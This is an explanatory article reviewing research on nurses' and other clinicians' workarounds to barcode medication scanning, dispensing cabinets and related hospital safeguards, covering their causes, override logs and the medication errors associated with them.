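# Clinician workarounds to barcode medication scanning and other hospital safety technologies

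## How hospital medication safeguards work and what counts as a workaround

Hospitals use several kinds of technology to catch medication errors before they harm a patient. Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and combinations. On the ward, a computer-controlled cabinet keeps drugs locked until a pharmacist has approved them. At the bedside, nurses scan the patient's wristband and the drug's package, and a computer checks both against the doctor's order. This check is usually called barcode medication administration, or barcode scanning. Afterwards, monitors sound an alarm if the patient's heart or breathing becomes abnormal.

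Clinicians often get around these safeguards. For example, a nurse might scan a spare copy of a patient's barcode rather than wake the patient to reach the wristband. Researchers call this a workaround, meaning a practice that departs from the prescribed procedure to get past a real or perceived obstacle to a goal. Some workarounds endanger patients, but others get an urgent drug to a patient who would otherwise have waited too long. Workarounds are easier to judge if you know what each safeguard does, so this section follows a single dose through the hospital.

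### From the doctor's order to the ward

When a patient in intensive care needs an antibiotic, the doctor chooses the drug, dose, frequency and duration. In many hospitals, the doctor types this into an order-entry system, software that checks each order as it comes in and shows a warning if the dose looks wrong or the drug reacts badly with another one the patient takes. A paper prescription adds a step where a mistake can happen. A clerk has to read and interpret it correctly, according to *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). A pharmacist then checks for interactions and allergies and releases the drug.

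In *Workarounds*, Savage, Halbesleben and colleagues (2024) mapped the remaining steps in the intensive care units of four American hospitals, in a project that ran from 2007 to 2009. At the academic hospital, staff faxed the doctor's written order to the pharmacy. The pharmacy sent the drug up or entered it in the ward's dispensing cabinet, which is computer-controlled and normally releases only drugs a pharmacist has approved for that patient. The nurse took the drug out, checked it against the order, checked the patient's identity, gave the drug and charted it. Someone also had to write down any spoken order and read it back.

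The pharmacy was the slow step, and nurses at the four hospitals waited from ten minutes to two hours for a drug to arrive. To avoid the wait, they could use an override function on their cabinets to take out a drug before the pharmacist had processed the order.

Bedside monitors act as a safeguard after the patient has received the drug. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, counts watching the patient's response as a separate stage of medication use, and monitors do part of that watching. Unlike the other safeguards, they check the patient and have no information about the drug, so their alarms also sound for problems that no drug caused.

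### The five rights and the seven steps of a scan

Before giving a drug, the nurse has to confirm what the profession calls the five rights: the right patient, drug, dose, route (by mouth or into a vein, for instance) and time. Nurses can do this by eye, and in the four hospitals that Savage and colleagues mapped they had no other way, because none of the four used bedside scanning. Scanning hands part of the comparison to a computer. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals that had it and listed the steps a nurse has to take:

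1. Scan your own ID badge to get into the system.
2. Fetch the drug from the supply area.
3. Check the drug's label against the patient's electronic medication record.
4. Scan the barcode on the drug.
5. Scan the barcode on the patient's wristband.
6. Give the drug.
7. Record that you have given it.

The computer needs the wristband scan to detect that a drug is about to go to the wrong patient, and the drug scan to check the drug, dose, route and time. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) describes four Dutch hospitals where the computer compared both barcodes with the electronic prescription and alerted the nurse to any mismatch. The nurse can then find the right drug or patient, or dismiss the warning and give a reason. The systems that Koppel and colleagues studied logged every warning,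 dismissal and dose in a central database.

The order of the steps matters too, because a warning helps only if it comes before the patient takes the drug. A nurse who gives the drug first and scans the empty packet later has recorded the dose without checking it. Even a correct scan misses some errors. The computer compares the drug with the order, so a wrong drug will pass if the doctor ordered it by mistake. The scanner also reads only the package label and can't measure how much of the contents the patient received. Nurses therefore still have to check by eye in step 3, and Koppel and colleagues count skipping that check and relying on the scanner alone as a workaround.

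### Why errors at the bedside matter most

Several checks can catch a mistake made early in the medication process. If a doctor orders ten times the right dose, the software may flag it, the pharmacist may query it, and the nurse may refuse to give it. When a nurse hands a patient the wrong tablet, only the patient is left to notice. In the 1995 research behind AHRQ's *Reducing and Preventing Adverse Drug Events To Decrease Hospital Costs*, ordering accounted for the largest share of errors, 39% to 49%, compared with 26% to 38% for nurses giving drugs. But Koppel and colleagues, citing earlier hospital studies, report that errors at the bedside are far less likely to be caught, and far more likely to reach the patient, than errors at any earlier stage.

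The Institute of Medicine estimated in *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007) that the average hospital patient is subject to one administration error a day. The estimate draws on a study of 36 health care facilities, in which observers watched staff give drugs and found errors in 11% of doses, not counting doses given at the wrong time. A hospital patient gets at least ten doses a day, so that rate works out to about one error a day.

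This figure is old and rough. The observations date from 2002 or earlier, and the error rate ranged from zero to 26% across facilities, with a median of 8.3%. An error also doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. The same report cites projections of 380,000 and 450,000 preventable drug injuries a year in American hospitals, which the committee thought too low but which still amount to far fewer than one per patient per day. Several later studies found fewer bedside errors after hospitals introduced scanning, but the PSNet primer, last reviewed in December 2024, still describes the rate of administration errors as high.

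### Hard stops and soft stops

A safeguard can be a hard stop, which the user cannot dismiss at the point of use, or a soft stop, which the user can dismiss, sometimes after giving a reason. The scanner's mismatch warning is a soft stop because a nurse can dismiss it by giving a short explanation.

*“I know I shouldn't but …” the inevitable tension of using workarounds* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025), an observational study of nurses at two Australian hospitals, describes both hard and soft stops in the hospitals' electronic medication records. At one hospital, a hard stop prevented nurses from confirming that they had given a drug outside their qualification. For example, a nurse with the more limited "enrolled" grade could log in but could not sign for an injection of heparin, a blood thinner, under the skin. The same software also made nurses confirm that they had read the pharmacist's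 instructions before continuing. This was a soft stop because nurses could click to confirm without reading them.

Hard stops differ in what they block. The heparin rule kept a nurse from recording the injection but could not prevent the injection itself. On the same wards, Debono and colleagues saw nurses give drugs before the software made them available and sign for them once it did. A dispensing cabinet is a stronger barrier because it physically holds the drug. It would be a full hard stop, but its override function makes it a soft one.

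Required fields are a middle case. At one of the hospitals, the software would not complete the record for digoxin, a heart drug, until the nurse entered the patient's pulse. The nurse could not dismiss the field, but software that checks only for a number would presumably accept an invented pulse.

### Three definitions of a workaround

Researchers have been slow to agree on what "workaround" means. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013) reviewed 58 studies in *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* and found that only 17 defined the term. Savage and colleagues criticized existing definitions for doing little to distinguish workarounds from errors, deviance or shortcuts.

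Kobayashi, Fussell and colleagues (2005), who observed and interviewed staff at a large teaching hospital, defined workarounds as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow". Koppel and colleagues use a broader definition, drawn from a 1990 study of errors and violations by drivers. They include staff actions that go against written or unwritten rules, or against what the system's designers intended, and add that the typical cause is a flaw in the system or in how the work is organised. The 2013 review by Debono and colleagues defines workarounds as behaviours that get round an evident or perceived hindrance so that the person can reach a goal, or reach it more easily, and that may differ from the procedure the organisation prescribes or intends.

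| Definition | What the person departs from | What prompts it | Temporary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Normal workflow | An exception | Yes |
| Koppel and colleagues | Rules, or the designers' intentions | Typically poor design, but any cause will do | Not necessarily |
| Debono and colleagues | Procedures the organisation prescribes or intends | A real or perceived hindrance to a goal | Not necessarily |

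A nurse whose computer cart is too wide for the door of a patient's room might spend two years scanning a copy of the patient barcode taped to the cart. This habit is a workaround as Koppel and colleagues and Debono and colleagues define the term, but not on a strict reading of Kobayashi and colleagues, who describe workarounds as temporary. Such habits are fairly common. Savage and colleagues found that workarounds began as one nurse's response to one obstacle and became routine for some nurses.

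An agency nurse who skips a second nurse's check because nobody told her that the hospital requires one has broken a rule, and Koppel and colleagues list ignorance of hospital policy among the causes of workarounds. But she was not trying to get past anything, so she does not fit Debono and colleagues' definition. Their definition is more useful for studying why people bypass safeguards because it includes the obstacle.

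In fieldwork, researchers tend to identify workarounds by comparing what staff do with the written procedure. For example, van der Veen and colleagues quote the 2005 definition, but their observers identified workarounds by comparing their notes after each round with the hospital's or ward's procedures. Counts made this way depend on what the procedures say, so if a hospital adopts a workaround as its official method, it is no longer counted. Koppel and colleagues suspected that some hospitals had done this before they arrived. Procedures also leave room for judgement. *Managerial workarounds in three European DRG systems*, a study of how hospital managers handle payment rules, treats adjusting the work within officially prescribed limits as ordinary discretion and going beyond those limits as a workaround.

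### Overrides, slips and sabotage

An override is a bypass that the system offers and records. With barcode scanning, a nurse overrides by recording a dose without a confirming scan and stating a reason. Koppel and colleagues describe a pharmacy that sent a 20 mg tablet for a 10 mg order. The nurse correctly gave half the tablet, dismissed the warning and wrote down why. When a nurse instead scans a patient barcode kept on the cart, the database shows a correct scan and no sign of the bypass, even though the patient may have been two rooms away.

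Slips differ from workarounds because the person means to follow the procedure and fails. For example, a nurse might take the wrong patient's tablets out of the drawer without noticing, which is the sort of error the scanner is there to catch. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* accordingly excludes one-off adaptations made in error from its definition. In sabotage, someone wants the safeguard to fail, as when a worker switches the labels on two syringes so that the scanner will pass the wrong drug. Koppel and colleagues found nothing malicious in the workarounds they identified, and Debono and colleagues excluded malicious violations from their 2013 review.

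A log does not always show which of these took place. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* mentions physicians who order the wrong drug on purpose because the warning that follows suggests the right one. In the log, such an order looks like a mistake.

Overrides also cause confusion because a button that the system provides can look like permission from the hospital, and sometimes it is. At one of the community hospitals that Savage and colleagues mapped, the intended process included a cabinet override, apparently for urgent orders. This is a permitted exception, a departure that the owner of the rule has allowed in advance. But two nurses in the same study regularly overrode the cabinet to get morphine for patients in pain and asked for the order afterwards, although the prescribed process begins with the order.

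Scanning systems sometimes allow overrides that hospital policy forbids, and the clearest case involves high-risk drugs. Hospitals often require a second nurse to confirm the drug, dose and patient before anyone gives one of these drugs, and they can set the scanning system to require a record of that check. Koppel and colleagues found that nurses could avoid this requirement by overriding the drug in the system. The system accepts and logs the override, but hospital policy still requires the second nurse.

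## Barcode scanning in five American hospitals

Between 2003 and 2006, Koppel and colleagues were working in two separate teams, one studying how nurses used barcode scanning at a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and the other doing the same at a group of four suburban hospitals on the East Coast. When they compared notes, they found that they had seen the same workarounds. They knew of no comprehensive list of these, so they combined their material to make one.

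### Five sources of evidence

At two of the hospitals, Koppel and colleagues made 62 structured observations of nurses giving drugs, and they shadowed 31 nurses. They interviewed 29 nurses, as well as pharmacists, nursing leaders and IT directors, some of whom worked at a sixth hospital. They sat in on hospital meetings about scanning and medication safety. At the Midwestern hospital, a team of nurses, pharmacists, doctors and engineers carried out a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they mapped every step of giving a drug and listed 202 ways it could fail, 92 of them involving the scanning system. The researchers also reviewed one month of override records from the four East Coast hospitals.

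Each method picks up things the others miss. An observer can see a nurse scan a barcode taped to a door frame, but the database records it as an ordinary scan. The database also holds the reasons nurses entered on shifts when no observer was present. The researchers checked each practice against hospital policy before counting it as a workaround.

The evidence is stronger for some workarounds than for others. The researchers found copied wristband barcodes with four of their five methods, but they identified the habit of giving a drug without checking for new orders only through the failure analysis. The nurses also knew they were being observed. The researchers expected this to make them follow the rules more closely, so the observations probably understate how often workarounds happened.

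### Fifteen types in three groups

The list has 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff skip a step; in one, they do steps in the wrong order; and in the other seven, they add a step or change how they carry one out.

| Group | What staff do | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Steps left out | Scan a drug without reading its label against the record | Wrong drug, dose or route |
| | Prescribe without looking at the record of drugs given (doctors) | Wrong drug, dose or route; poor monitoring |
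| | Give a drug without reading the conditions attached to it | Wrong drug, dose, route or time |
| | Skip the second nurse's check, or confirm it without looking | Wrong drug, dose or route |
| | Give a drug without checking for new orders | Wrong drug, dose or route |
| | Give a drug without scanning the patient | Wrong patient |
| | Give a drug without scanning its barcode | Wrong drug, dose, route or time |
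| Steps out of order | Record a dose before the patient has taken it | Missed dose |
| Steps added or changed | Scan a patient barcode that is not on the patient | Wrong patient |
| | Prepare and carry several patients' drugs together | Wrong patient |
| | Scan barcodes after taking the drugs out of their packages | Wrong drug, dose or route |
| | Scan one package several times | Wrong drug or dose |
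| | Take the scanner into the room and leave the cart outside | Wrong patient |
| | Give part of a dose and record the whole | Wrong dose given or recorded |
| | Mute the sound | Any of these |

The groups overlap. For example, a nurse who scans a barcode on a door frame adds one step to skip another, and Koppel and colleagues mention copied barcodes under both headings.

Some types of workaround stem from software design, or from a lack of access or training, more than from haste. The conditions attached to a drug did not fit on the main screen, so nurses could read them only by clicking an icon. The icon looked the same whether or not there were any conditions to read, and it did not change when someone updated them. Nurses therefore missed instructions they would presumably have read on paper. Some doctors did not check the record of drugs given because they had no login or no training.

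### How a wrong drug passes the scan

Staff stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, carts, supply cupboards, clipboards and the scanners. Some nurses carried copies on a belt ring or wore several on a sleeve. Scanning the patient's barcode guards against a mix-up only if the barcode is on the patient's wrist. When it is on the door frame, the scan can confirm that Mr Brown should have this drug at this hour, but not that the man in the bed is Mr Brown. If a nurse carrying several copies scans the wrong patient's copy and both patients take the same drug, the computer will accept the scan and record the dose for the wrong person.

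Scanning one package several times defeats the check on the drug. Suppose a patient needs 200 mg and the drug comes in individually packaged 50 mg tablets. The nurse should scan all four packages, but scanning one of them four times is quicker, and the computer still counts 200 mg. If another package holds a stronger tablet, or a different drug that looks similar, the nurse gets no warning.

Nurses also collected several patients' drugs on one trip to the supply room and carried them in their pockets or together on the cart, sometimes after scanning them. A nurse could then scan the right patient's wristband at the bedside but hand over another patient's tablets. Both scans would be genuine, but they would not apply to the tablets she gave.

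Some nurses unwrapped all of a patient's tablets first and stuck the empty packages on their sleeve or cart so that they could scan the barcodes in one sweep. If the patient could not swallow everything, the leftover tablets stayed on the cart without labels, and more accumulated as the cart went from room to room.

A nurse can also do every scan properly and miss a warning. Some carts were too wide for the patient's room, and others had to stay plugged into a socket in the corridor. The nurse scanned the drugs at the cart, then took them and the scanner into the room and scanned the wristband. If it was the wrong patient, the warning appeared on a screen in the corridor. The nurse might have heard the alert, but staff sometimes muted the sound because they worried about disturbing patients.

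The "out of order" group has only one type of workaround, recording a dose too early. The software prompted nurses to record the dose as soon as they had scanned the drug, when they might still have to crush a tablet or assemble an infusion. If the patient then refused the drug or vomited, the record already showed the dose as given.

### A 4 mg order and a 10 mg syringe

In one of the study's examples, a doctor orders 4 mg of morphine, but the ward has only 10 mg syringes. When the nurse scans a syringe, the system warns of an overdose because the barcode represents the full 10 mg. She plans to give the correct dose, but she has to override the warning and give a reason before she can continue. The software also fills in 10 mg as the amount given, so she has to take extra steps to correct the entry to 4 mg and explain the difference.

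If she skips the correction, the patient still gets the right dose, 4 mg, but the record shows 10 mg. If the patient is still in pain, a colleague who reads the record later might conclude that morphine is not working, or that it is too soon to give more. The record also omits the 6 mg left in the syringe.

Some false overdose warnings result from what the hospital buys, so nurses can't prevent them. Koppel and colleagues mention hospital stocks of 10 mg morphine syringes when the typical dose was 2 mg, so an ordinary dose would set off the overdose warning. A nurse who sees that warning every time she correctly gives morphine has little reason to stop and read it when she has made a mistake.

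A dose that is too small causes a similar problem. If the order is for 20 mg and the pharmacy sends one 10 mg tablet, the nurse has to record a partial dose, explain why, and create a new order for the remainder. As a shortcut, she can scan the tablet twice, which records the full 20 mg, and remember to give the other half when it arrives. If she forgets, or her shift ends first, nothing in the record will prompt anyone else to give it.

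### Thirty-one causes

Koppel and colleagues sorted 31 probable causes into five groups, the largest of which are organisational (12 causes) and technological (11). The technological causes include lost wireless connections, screens that timed out, and scanners that beeped for almost everything, which made wrong scans hard to tell from good ones by sound. Batteries failed so often that staff charged them constantly, which made them fail sooner, and one hospital system eventually replaced all the batteries in its machines. This group also includes too much trust in the technology, as some nurses stopped reading labels because they expected the scanner to catch any mistake.

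Organisational causes of the workarounds included oversized syringes, thin staffing, poor training and drugs that arrived without a usable barcode. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a sticker reminding staff to scan. Hospital policy required the pharmacy to put barcodes on drugs that patients brought from home, but it often did not. Nurses caring for patients in isolation had to choose between contaminating the scanner and covering it with a plastic bag that might stop it from reading barcodes.

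The three task-related causes are unfamiliar types of barcode, packaging already thrown away, and a scanning procedure that took longer than the alternatives. The two patient-related causes are wristbands that nurses could not reach, for example under sterile drapes, and patients who were asleep, agitated, breastfeeding or in the shower. The three environmental causes are noise, areas without a wireless signal, and drugs kept far from the scanner. A nurse giving insulin had to take the vial from the refrigerator to the scanner and back before going to the patient.

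Every cause contributed to more than one type of workaround. Staff had 19 possible reasons for giving a drug without scanning it, and the slowness of the procedure contributed to 14 of the 15 types of workaround. This makes workarounds hard to remove one at a time, since a nurse whose scanner now works may still skip the scan because the patient is asleep. Organisational and technological causes each contributed to all 15 types, and patient-related causes contributed to seven. The researchers inferred many of these links from observation and discussion, and did not try to measure which causes mattered most.

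### One month of overrides

The override records show how often nurses openly went around the scanner. In December 2005, staff at the four East Coast hospitals gave and recorded 307,698 doses. In 274,550 cases, the system gave no warning, or the nurse responded to the warning by cancelling or changing the drug. The researchers excluded another 1,376 overrides with ambiguous reasons or other complications, which left 31,772 drug overrides, or 10.3% of doses. They analyzed patient identification the same way and found 6,035 overrides in 142,203 instances, or 4.2%.

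The table shows the most common reasons. The percentages are shares of all drug overrides or all patient overrides.

| Reason recorded | Drug overrides | Patient overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Would not scan, with no further explanation | 24,620 (77.5%) | 318 (5.3%) |
| Barcode or wristband missing or unreadable | 5,062 (15.9%) | 3,631 (60.2%) |
| Unusual case, such as a patient's own drugs | 1,385 (4.4%) | 8 (0.1%) |
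| Part dose or different form of the drug | 1,098 (3.5%) | None listed |
| Flat battery or other equipment failure | 575 (1.8%) | 1,334 (22.1%) |
| Scanning did not fit the situation, such as isolation | 259 (0.8%) | 703 (11.6%) |

The causes overlap, so their shares should not be added up. The drug overrides listed by cause total 33,175, which is 1,403 more than the actual number of overrides, so the researchers must have counted some under more than one cause. For instance, a patient's own unlabelled drug is both an unusual case and a drug without a barcode.

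The patient column is fairly informative. Three in five patient overrides involved an unusable wristband, a problem hospitals can address. The drug column is much less informative, because for more than three quarters of its overrides the only recorded reason is that the barcode would not scan. The label, the scanner or the way the nurse held it could have been at fault, and some of these nurses may not have tried to scan the drug.

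There is good reason to doubt the explanations recorded for overrides, since few people will write in a permanent log that they were in a hurry. Only 35 of the 31,772 drug overrides were attributed to slow or difficult scanning, although the researchers linked slowness to nearly every workaround they saw.

The order of the menu may also affect which reason nurses choose for not scanning. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications*, a study of 613,868 doses on five London wards in 2019 and 2020, found that "barcode unreadable" was the most common reason given on four of them. It was also the first option on the menu, and observers saw nurses in busy areas dismiss the prompt without trying to scan. In *Survey Shows Room for Improvement with Three New Best Practices for Hospitals*, a 2026 survey by the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, hospital staff reported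 that nurses often chose the first reason listed, in this case a broken scanner, so the hospital never learned which barcodes were faulty.

Koppel and colleagues warn that their log records staff explanations and does not measure how common each workaround or cause was. The 10.3% override rate includes acceptable overrides, such as when a nurse checks a drug by eye because its label is torn, but misses scans of copied wristbands, which are not recorded as overrides.

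Scanning caught mistakes in these hospitals. Between June 2006 and May 2007, nurses at the four East Coast hospitals apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 mismatch warnings, for example by fetching a different drug. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with nearly 38,000 overrides in December 2005. If the two periods are comparable, nurses overrode the system about 19 times for each apparent catch. The data on catches are unpublished, and some catches may have been false alarms. Still, they give hospitals a reason to want nurses to keep scanning despite the overrides. Researchers in the Netherlands later measured the errors that accompany workarounds.

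### Earlier observations in veterans' hospitals

Many of the habits that Koppel and colleagues catalogued were already visible when the Veterans Health Administration introduced scanning in all its hospitals for American military veterans. Patterson, Cook and Render (2002), in *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding*, looked for new ways the system might lead to errors. Patterson watched seven nurses at one hospital for 21 hours before scanning began, and 26 nurses at three hospitals for 60 hours afterwards. She promised them that no manager would receive information that could lead to punishment.

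This software was stricter than the systems in the 2008 study because nurses could not override a mismatch warning. But they could still get around the check by typing in the number of a wristband or drug instead of scanning it. All the nurses typed in at least one patient's number, and all believed that typing seven digits was quicker than wheeling a large cart into the room. Nurses also scanned an ID card, a wristband lying on the table beside the patient, or a wristband stapled into the paper record next to the patient's photograph. At two of the hospitals, they scanned several patients' drugs in a batch before giving any of them.

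The nurses had reasons besides speed. In this software, a nurse had to scan the wristband to see the list of drugs due, so nurses were meant to go to the patient before preparing the drugs. Patients then asked for things while the nurse was working. Several nurses explained that they skipped the wristband check to avoid distractions while they looked for mistakes in the orders.

In one case, the record showed the wrong time for an urgent drug. A nurse on a short-staffed ward took in a new patient with continuing chest pain. He expected the doctor to order heart drugs at once, but the scanning system showed none because it displayed only orders that a pharmacist had verified. He found two pending orders in the separate order-entry system, borrowed one of the drugs from another patient's drawer and gave it to the new patient. He could not record the dose until the scanning system displayed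 the order. When he scanned the drug several hours later, the software entered the time of the scan as the time of the dose. Correcting it required a long and confusing series of commands in a different program, and he left it uncorrected. A nurse on the next shift could have relied on that time and given the next dose too late.

Patterson and colleagues grouped 67 such episodes and identified five side effects of scanning. Nurses skipped steps when they were busy, and the software removed some drugs from the list without warning. In one case, it removed a chemotherapy drug that staff had delayed because the patient had no usable vein access. Nurses noticed the missing drugs in the cases observed, but they thought the design could lead to missed doses.

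Unusual orders also became harder to handle. One pharmacist spent 17 minutes turning one order for a gradually decreasing dose into 14 orders that nurses could scan, a job that had previously taken under a minute. Doctors and nurses lost some of their shared view of the patient's treatment. None of seven trainee doctors routinely checked the scanning record, but they estimated that they had reviewed each patient's drugs about three times a week at a hospital with paper records.

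The fifth side effect was pressure to do the tasks the computer measured. The software required a typed explanation for late drugs, and nurses at every hospital became anxious about it. One nurse believed colleagues would put off other work to give drugs on time. Before scanning was introduced, Patterson had seen nurses interrupt a drug round for tasks such as fixing the restraints of a patient at risk of falling. She did not measure whether they did so less often afterwards.

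The two American studies seem to disagree about which scan nurses bypass more often. Patterson and colleagues saw nurses skip the wristband scan more often than the drug scan, but in the East Coast log the override rate was more than twice as high for drugs (per dose) as for patients (per identification). Both findings can be true, because the log records the scan of a copied wristband as a success. Differences in wristbands, labels and software could also explain some of the gap.

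### What remains unsolved

Hospitals have had two decades to fix these problems, and some have made progress. Software changes, new policies and training reduced several workarounds in the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied. But *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies from six countries and found barriers to scanning in all of them and workarounds in eight. Missing or damaged barcodes remained a major problem, despite efforts to set standards for putting one on every individual package. Scanning was still difficult in emergencies and isolation rooms. In some studies, nurses in isolation rooms split the work, with one giving the drugs and the other scanning them.

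The review is weaker evidence of persistence than its date suggests. The reviewers searched the literature in November 2022 and did not assess the quality of the 11 studies they included. One of these was the 2008 paper by Koppel and colleagues, and several items in the review's lists closely follow that paper's wording. The review does add evidence on management. Some of the studies found that comparing individual nurses' scanning rates made matters worse, as did guilt about failing to complete the procedure. The reviewers also list both allowing workarounds and preventing them as things that helped, so the studies conflict on how much freedom nurses should have.

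Newer evidence comes from a children's hospital in Helsinki that introduced barcode technology in 2020. Laakkonen, Kvarnström and colleagues (2026), in *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, held three group discussions with 14 clinical pharmacists in January 2023. The pharmacists valued the system, and new staff in particular felt safer with it. But many ampoules had a barcode only on their cardboard box, and staff did not want to take a whole box out of the refrigerator for one dose because the other ampoules would warm up. On some wards, staff cut the barcodes off the boxes and kept them in the medicine room to scan.

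Scanning a cut-out barcode instead of the ampoule is like scanning a copy of a patient's wristband on a door frame. The computer confirms that the barcode matches the order but can't check the ampoule in the pharmacist's hand. The pharmacists also described staff who scanned one ampoule after using several, and staff who scanned the ingredients in one room and then mixed them from memory in another. Nurses sometimes skipped scanning when a child was asleep because they feared the scanner's light or sound would wake the child. These are pharmacists' accounts from one hospital, partly about what nurses do, and they can't show how often these things happened.

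Nurses who start scanning may not keep it up. On the five London wards, the share of drugs that nurses scanned over 16 months ranged from 5.6% to 67%, and scanning declined on four wards. On the busiest ward, it fell from around 25% to around 5%. It rose from under 20% to over 55% on the fifth ward, where a senior nurse ran a campaign that recognised the best scanners and discussed problems with the team. The last months of the study fell in the Covid-19 pandemic, which may explain some of the decline on the other wards. In *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals*, a study of a British programme that also tracks implants, staff likewise reported that people slipped back into old habits after a few months.

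Copied barcodes also remain in use. In a 2026 ECRI survey, only 53% of the 93 respondents said their hospitals fully took steps to stop staff scanning barcodes that stand in for the real product or patient. One complained that there was no way to stop nurses using barcode images they had found online. The respondents chose to take part and rated their own hospitals, so the true share may be lower. Users also still mistook the scanner's beep for a sign that the drug was correct, when it meant only that the scanner had read the barcode.

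Better barcodes would not solve the problem of part doses, because a scan cannot measure how much of a drug the patient receives. The Helsinki pharmacists saw this as a weakness in treating children, who often need a fraction of a tablet or a small volume from an ampoule.

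## Four Dutch hospitals and the errors that accompany skipped scans

Hospitals accept the extra work of scanning because it prevents errors. Poon, Keohane and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, studied an American teaching hospital that was introducing scanning together with an electronic record of the drugs each patient received. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses on units with and without the system. Excluding timing errors, they found errors in 11.5% of doses without the system and 6.8% with it, a fall of about two fifths.

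Two clinicians then judged which errors could have harmed a patient. The rate of these errors fell from 3.1% of doses to 1.6%. Nurses also gave fewer doses at the wrong time, but the rate of potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly. Mistakes in copying out doctors' orders, which occurred at a rate of 6.1% without the system, disappeared. That gain probably came from the electronic record rather than scanning, since nobody has to copy out an order already in the computer.

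Poon and colleagues did not assign units to the system at random, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. The 6.8% rate covers whole units, so it presumably includes some doses that nurses gave without scanning, and perfect use might have lowered it.

Results elsewhere were less consistent. Van der Veen's doctoral thesis, *Information technology and medication safety* (2018), cites a review in which three studies found fewer administration errors after hospitals introduced scanning and one found more. Poor training and workarounds were among the suspected reasons for the increase. The question is still open, and in November 2025 Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues published a plan for a new British evaluation, *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*.

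### Following 272 nurses

When van der Veen began his research, others had described workarounds in detail, but few had counted them or checked whether errors came with them. He and his colleagues set out to do both. They published their protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt et al., 2017), after they had finished collecting data but before they had results.

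Eight Dutch hospitals used scanning when the researchers planned the study, and four took part. Three pharmacy students passed an exam and practised on the wards for a week, then followed nurses on medical and surgical wards between 2014 and 2016. According to the protocol, the students would tell the nurses that they were there to monitor how the ward's drug distribution system performed. The nurses therefore knew that someone was watching, but not that the student was noting skipped scans. After each drug round, the student checked her notes against the ward's procedures to find workarounds, and against a printout of the patient's prescriptions to find errors.

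After discarding 228 incomplete observations, the researchers had data on 5,793 doses that 272 nurses gave to 1,230 patients. In the protocol, they had assumed that nurses would use a workaround for about 8% of doses. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) reported 66% in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*. In 2020, van der Veen and colleagues reported 62.7% (3,633 of 5,793 doses) from the same observations. They did not explain the difference, which does not affect the rest of this section.

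The researchers sorted the workarounds with a scheme adapted from the American list by Koppel and colleagues. The largest group, 1,307 doses or 36% of those with a workaround, involved departures from procedure, such as scanning nothing at all. In another 1,017 cases (28%), the problem was the patient's barcode, for example because the patient wore no wristband. In 400 cases (11%), the problem was how nurses scanned the drug. They scanned drugs well before giving them, scanned several patients' drugs together, or ignored an alert.

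These counts depend on what each hospital allowed. When a patient needed several tablets of the same drug, one hospital required nurses to scan every tablet, while two others told them to scan one and type in the number. At some of the hospitals, staff attached short-stay surgical patients' wristbands to the drug cart instead of to the patients. Nurses who scanned the bands there were following the procedure, although Koppel and colleagues would have listed this as a workaround. At one hospital, the official procedure for a sleeping patient was to leave the drug at the bedside, record it as given and check at two in the morning.

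### Patients per nurse and the evening round

In their 2020 paper, van der Veen and colleagues looked for the conditions in which nurses used workarounds most. One was staffing, which they measured as the number of patients on the ward per registered nurse on the shift. With five or fewer patients per nurse, nurses used a workaround for 1,412 doses and followed the procedure for 1,755. With six or more, they used a workaround for 2,221 doses and followed the procedure for 405.

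The researchers report such comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of a workaround are the number of doses with one divided by the number without. The odds were 0.80 (1,412/1,755) on the better-staffed shifts and 5.48 (2,221/405) on the others. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 6.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that staffing made no difference.

The published odds ratio is 5.61, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values the data support) from 2.90 to 10.83. It differs from 6.8 because the researchers used a statistical model that allows for similarities among doses given by one nurse or on one ward, and adjusts for other conditions such as the time of day and the type of drug. Workarounds rose from 45% of doses to 85% on badly staffed shifts, which is less than double. An odds ratio looks much larger than the difference in shares when an event is this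 common, so neither ratio means that workarounds were five or six times as common on those shifts.

The table shows this and some of the other comparisons. The shares are simple divisions of the published counts.

| Condition | Doses with a workaround | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer patients per nurse | 45% | Baseline |
| Six or more patients per nurse | 85% | 5.61 (2.90–10.83) |
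| Round from 6 to 10 a.m. | 54% | Baseline |
| Round from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. | 62% | 1.57 (0.93–2.66) |
| Round from 2 to 6 p.m. | 50% | 1.60 (1.05–2.45) |
| Round from 6 to 10 p.m. | 94% | 3.60 (2.11–6.14) |
| Drug taken by mouth | 62% | Baseline |
| Drug given another way | 67% | 1.28 (1.05–1.57) |
| Nurse with under two years' experience | 60% | Baseline |
| Nurse with two years or more | 63% | 1.03 (0.60–1.76) |
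| At least 99% of drugs barcoded | 53% | Baseline |
| Under 99% of drugs barcoded | 66% | 1.22 (0.47–3.15) |

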